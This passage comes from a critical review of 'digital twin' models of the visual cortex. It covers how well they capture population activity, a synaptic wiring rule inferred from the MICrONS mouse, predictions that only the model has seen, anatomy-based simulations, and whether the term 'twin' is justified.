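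Better prediction of single neurons didn't fix this. Training only on the most reliable neurons raised the correlation with averaged responses by 37% but left α unchanged. Using a different dataset, a transformer or a ResNet-50 with a fitted readout didn't fix it either. Training the network on the correlations between neurons, instead of their individual responses, raised α to 0.93. Dropout, a standard method that randomly switches off units during training, did work. With 40% of units off, α reached 1.06, but the network then predicted single neurons less accurately. The version with the less realistic population would therefore have won a contest scored on single-neuron accuracy.

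The other experiment measured how well a classifier could identify objects from the activity of four visual areas as the objects turned, moved and changed size. In mice, AL did best, followed by LM, V1 and RL. The original network did about equally well in all four. Networks trained with enough dropout put LM, V1 and RL in the right order but wrongly put AL last.

One likely reason is that every area's neurons are predicted from the same final layer. In a later model from the same group, described in *Anatomically inspired digital twins capture hierarchical object representations in visual cortex*, Luconi, Liscai and colleagues (2025) predicted each area from its own depth in the shared network. This reproduced the changes in object information from area to area significantly better than predicting every area from the last layer, and better than changing the architecture, the regularisation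 or the training objective. The network still contains no cortical wiring, but adding just the order of the areas helped.

Part of the mismatch may arise because the test images were unlike the films the network was trained on. Liscai and colleagues suspect this is the cause for striped patterns, where even dropout failed. That would still be a problem for a digital twin, since the main reason to build one is to predict responses to images the animal never saw.

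### Tuning that predicts synapses

The best evidence for the name "digital twin" comes from the twin of the MICrONS mouse. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used it to study which neurons connect to each other. They took 148 neurons whose outgoing fibres people had checked by hand, and 4,811 neurons that received synapses from them. For comparison, they used neurons whose branches came within five micrometres of one of these fibres without forming a synapse with it.

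The twin represents what a neuron responds to (its readout weights) separately from the location of its receptive field (its readout position). Where their fibres came close enough to connect, neurons with similar weights were more likely to form a synapse. This was true within V1, within the higher areas, and for both feedforward and feedback connections between them. Having nearby receptive fields generally didn't make a synapse more likely at these encounters, but fibres tended to run alongside the branches of neurons with nearby receptive fields. Position thus seems to influence where a fibre grows, and response preference seems to influence which of its encounters become synapses.

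Although the network was trained only on films and recorded responses, its weights predicted something about anatomy. They also predicted connections better than the neurons' preferred orientations did. The team repeated the central analysis with correlations measured directly from the mouse's recordings and found the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of the twin.

The twin was better than the recordings for estimating how similarly pairs of neurons respond to films. The MICrONS mouse had seen only six clips, ten times each. In other mice, the researchers measured similarity with 30 repeated clips and used that as a benchmark. The twins' estimates were closer to the benchmark than direct measurements from six clips were, so an experimenter with limited time could reasonably prefer a twin's estimates to direct measurements.

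The effect is a tendency that doesn't determine how individual neurons are wired. For instance, the correlation between how similarly two connected neurons respond and the size of their synapse was 0.032, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in size. All the anatomical data come from one mouse, and the team excluded neurons that responded unreliably or that the twin predicted poorly.

Ding, Fahey and colleagues report several biases. The twin tends to place receptive fields closer to the centre of the monitor than standard measurements do, though the main results held when the team estimated the positions differently. The reconstruction misses some synapses, so a few of the "unconnected" pairs probably do connect, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Automatic detection may also favour large synapses. Ding and colleagues treat the network as a black box and warn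 against reading too much into its internal representations, but their own use of the weights is justified because they checked the results against recordings and anatomy.

### Images that only the model has seen

Some findings have less of this support. Karantzas and colleagues argue that many neurons in V1 and V4 have a fairly high resting firing rate, which one feature raises and another lowers. They ran 1.2 million photographs through their twins and examined those with the highest and lowest predicted responses. In 315 of 443 V1 neurons and 168 of 205 V4 neurons, the predicted responses were graded enough to examine both ends. The images with the lowest predicted responses for a neuron resembled one another about as much as those with the highest did.

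Real recordings support part of this. For each neuron, the team took the test photograph with the lowest predicted response and checked how the neuron had responded when the monkey saw it. Neurons with graded responses had tended to fire below their resting rate. For the more selective neurons, which barely fire for most images, the model couldn't identify the least exciting photographs. Separately trained networks also made predictions for the chosen images that agreed with those of the original networks, but they had learned from the same recordings and could share the model's gaps.

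The test set had 75 photographs for V1 and 150 for V4. The most suppressive images, which were either chosen from 1.2 million images or designed with the model, have not been shown to the monkeys. The evidence that responses vary smoothly from one preferred feature to the other also comes from the model's predictions. In V4, similarity to the two features explained 23% of the variance in predicted activity. I expect the suppression to hold up, but the particular features that cause it are still hypotheses. Earlier closed-loop experiments don't settle this, because almost all of them tested images meant to excite neurons.

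The same applies to the verbal descriptions of neurons by Lad and colleagues, who also checked them against twins and not in monkeys.

### Simulations built from anatomy

Other groups start from the parts and connections of the cortex and hope that realistic activity will follow. In 2015 the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a tiny piece of rat cortex, based on the shapes and electrical properties of cells from many animals. The team inferred most of the connections from where the simulated branches came close to each other and from statistics on real synapses. The MICrONS results suggest that this method is incomplete, because neurons with similar preferences connect more often than their closeness alone would explain.

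In 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese partners simulated a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Users of the simulation can silence a cell type or cut a pathway and watch the effects spread, which they can't do with a functional twin. Whether those effects are realistic depends on many connection strengths that nobody has measured. The simulation also combines data from many mice, so it can't be checked neuron by neuron against recordings from a single mouse. By the National Academies' criteria, it does well on structure but poorly on updating and on representing one specific animal, roughly the reverse of Walker and Sinz's model.

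In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues published a model of the fruit fly's visual system that combines the two approaches. They took the connections between 64 cell types from a reconstruction of the fly's brain, and set the unknown properties of cells and synapses by training the network to detect motion in videos. They didn't fit it to recordings of neurons, yet its predictions about which cells prefer light or dark, and which respond to a particular direction of motion, agreed with 26 earlier studies. Each unit stands for a known type of cell at a known place, so silencing a cell type has a definite meaning in the model. The model represents a typical fly, which matters less than it would for a monkey because wiring varies relatively little between flies. No comparable wiring diagram exists for macaque visual cortex.

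### Whole-brain twins and the stranger test

Whole-brain models have a stronger claim to represent an individual. *Principles and Operation of Virtual Brain Twins* (2026) defines a virtual brain twin as a "personalized digital replica of an individual's brain", built from that person's structural and functional scans. Each unit in these models usually represents a whole brain region.

In a 2026 *Nature Neuroscience* study, Andrea Luppi and colleagues tested whether such models are specific to the person they represent. Most current models performed barely better with that person's own wiring diagram than with a random stranger's. *How to Build a Digital ‘Twin’ of the Human Brain*, their account of the study in MedBound Times, calls these models "more like distant cousins". Models became more realistic when the brain's systems could compete as well as cooperate, and without competition they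 tended to be too generic.

Visual-cortex modellers could run the same test on a model's core, since the readouts are fitted to individual neurons and are therefore specific to the animal by construction. They could fit readouts for new neurons in one mouse twice, once using a core trained on that mouse and once using a core trained on the same amount of data from another mouse. If the other mouse's core did just as well, the network would have learned mouse vision in general, and only the readouts would be specific to the animal. Wang and colleagues' success with a core trained on eight other mice points in that direction, although their pooled core was trained on far more data than the core they compared it with.

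The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, a September 2026 announcement of a review by researchers at Warwick and Fudan University, sets a similarly strict standard. The review's lead researcher, Ruohan Zhang, says a digital twin brain "represents a specific individual and remains connected to the biological brain through data". Current models are largely static, and Zhang's team thinks the main limit is how much of a living brain anyone can measure, rather than computing power. Scientists have mapped every connection in a roundworm with 302 neurons, but doing the same for the 86 billion in a human brain is far beyond current technology.

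Some models already update in real time, but in less detail. *Digital twin brain simulator for real-time consciousness monitoring and virtual intervention* describes a simulator based on recordings from electrodes on the surface of primates' brains, which pick up the combined activity of large groups of cells. The visual-cortex models represent thousands of identified neurons but have no continuing connection to them.

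### What "functional" promises

Researchers can answer much of this criticism by pointing to the word "functional", which limits the claim to a twin's input-output behaviour. Sinz, who helped popularise the term, is modest about it in *Functional digital twins in visual neuroscience* (2024), saying that models are "sometimes referred to as digital twins" because they can predict responses to arbitrary images. He adds that his group verifies surprising predictions by experiment.

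This is a fair defence against some of the tests. A functional twin isn't meant to predict what happens when neurons are silenced, so silencing tests don't count against it, and differences between hidden layers don't matter if nobody draws conclusions from them. But the defence doesn't cover Liscai and colleagues' results, because the joint activity of a population is also output. The claim about "arbitrary images" is also broad, and Wang and colleagues' model only partly met it when tested on new kinds of stimulus.

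People who use the term "digital twin" don't always keep to its narrow meaning. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* defines a sensory twin as a learned mapping from stimuli to responses, but also says that such models capture more of the "computational principles" behind perception as their predictions improve. It proposes building a twin of the whole primate visual system and examining it internally to learn how the brain copes with misleading images. Lima and colleagues' results give this idea some support, since better predictors had more V1-like internal activity, but their two models with tied scores show why a good score isn't enough. Adeli's "digital visual brain" goes further by simulating how disturbing one region affects another. A model fitted to responses can produce such a simulation, but only an experiment that disturbs the region in a real brain can show whether it is right. DiCarlo points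 out that researchers can observe every part of a ventral-stream model, but most of those parts have no confirmed counterpart in the animal.

Ding, Fahey and colleagues are more careful, except when they call the model of the MICrONS mouse an "immortalized digital twin" that other scientists can keep using for experiments. The model is valuable because nothing else lets people test new films on neurons whose synapses they can also inspect. But by the engineering definition, it could no longer qualify as a digital twin once the mouse died, because new recordings from the mouse could no longer correct the model and the mouse could no longer benefit from it. "Digital model" would be accurate. "Digital twin" fits best during a closed-loop experiment, when an animal's recordings are still changing the model and researchers are using the model to choose what the animal sees next.
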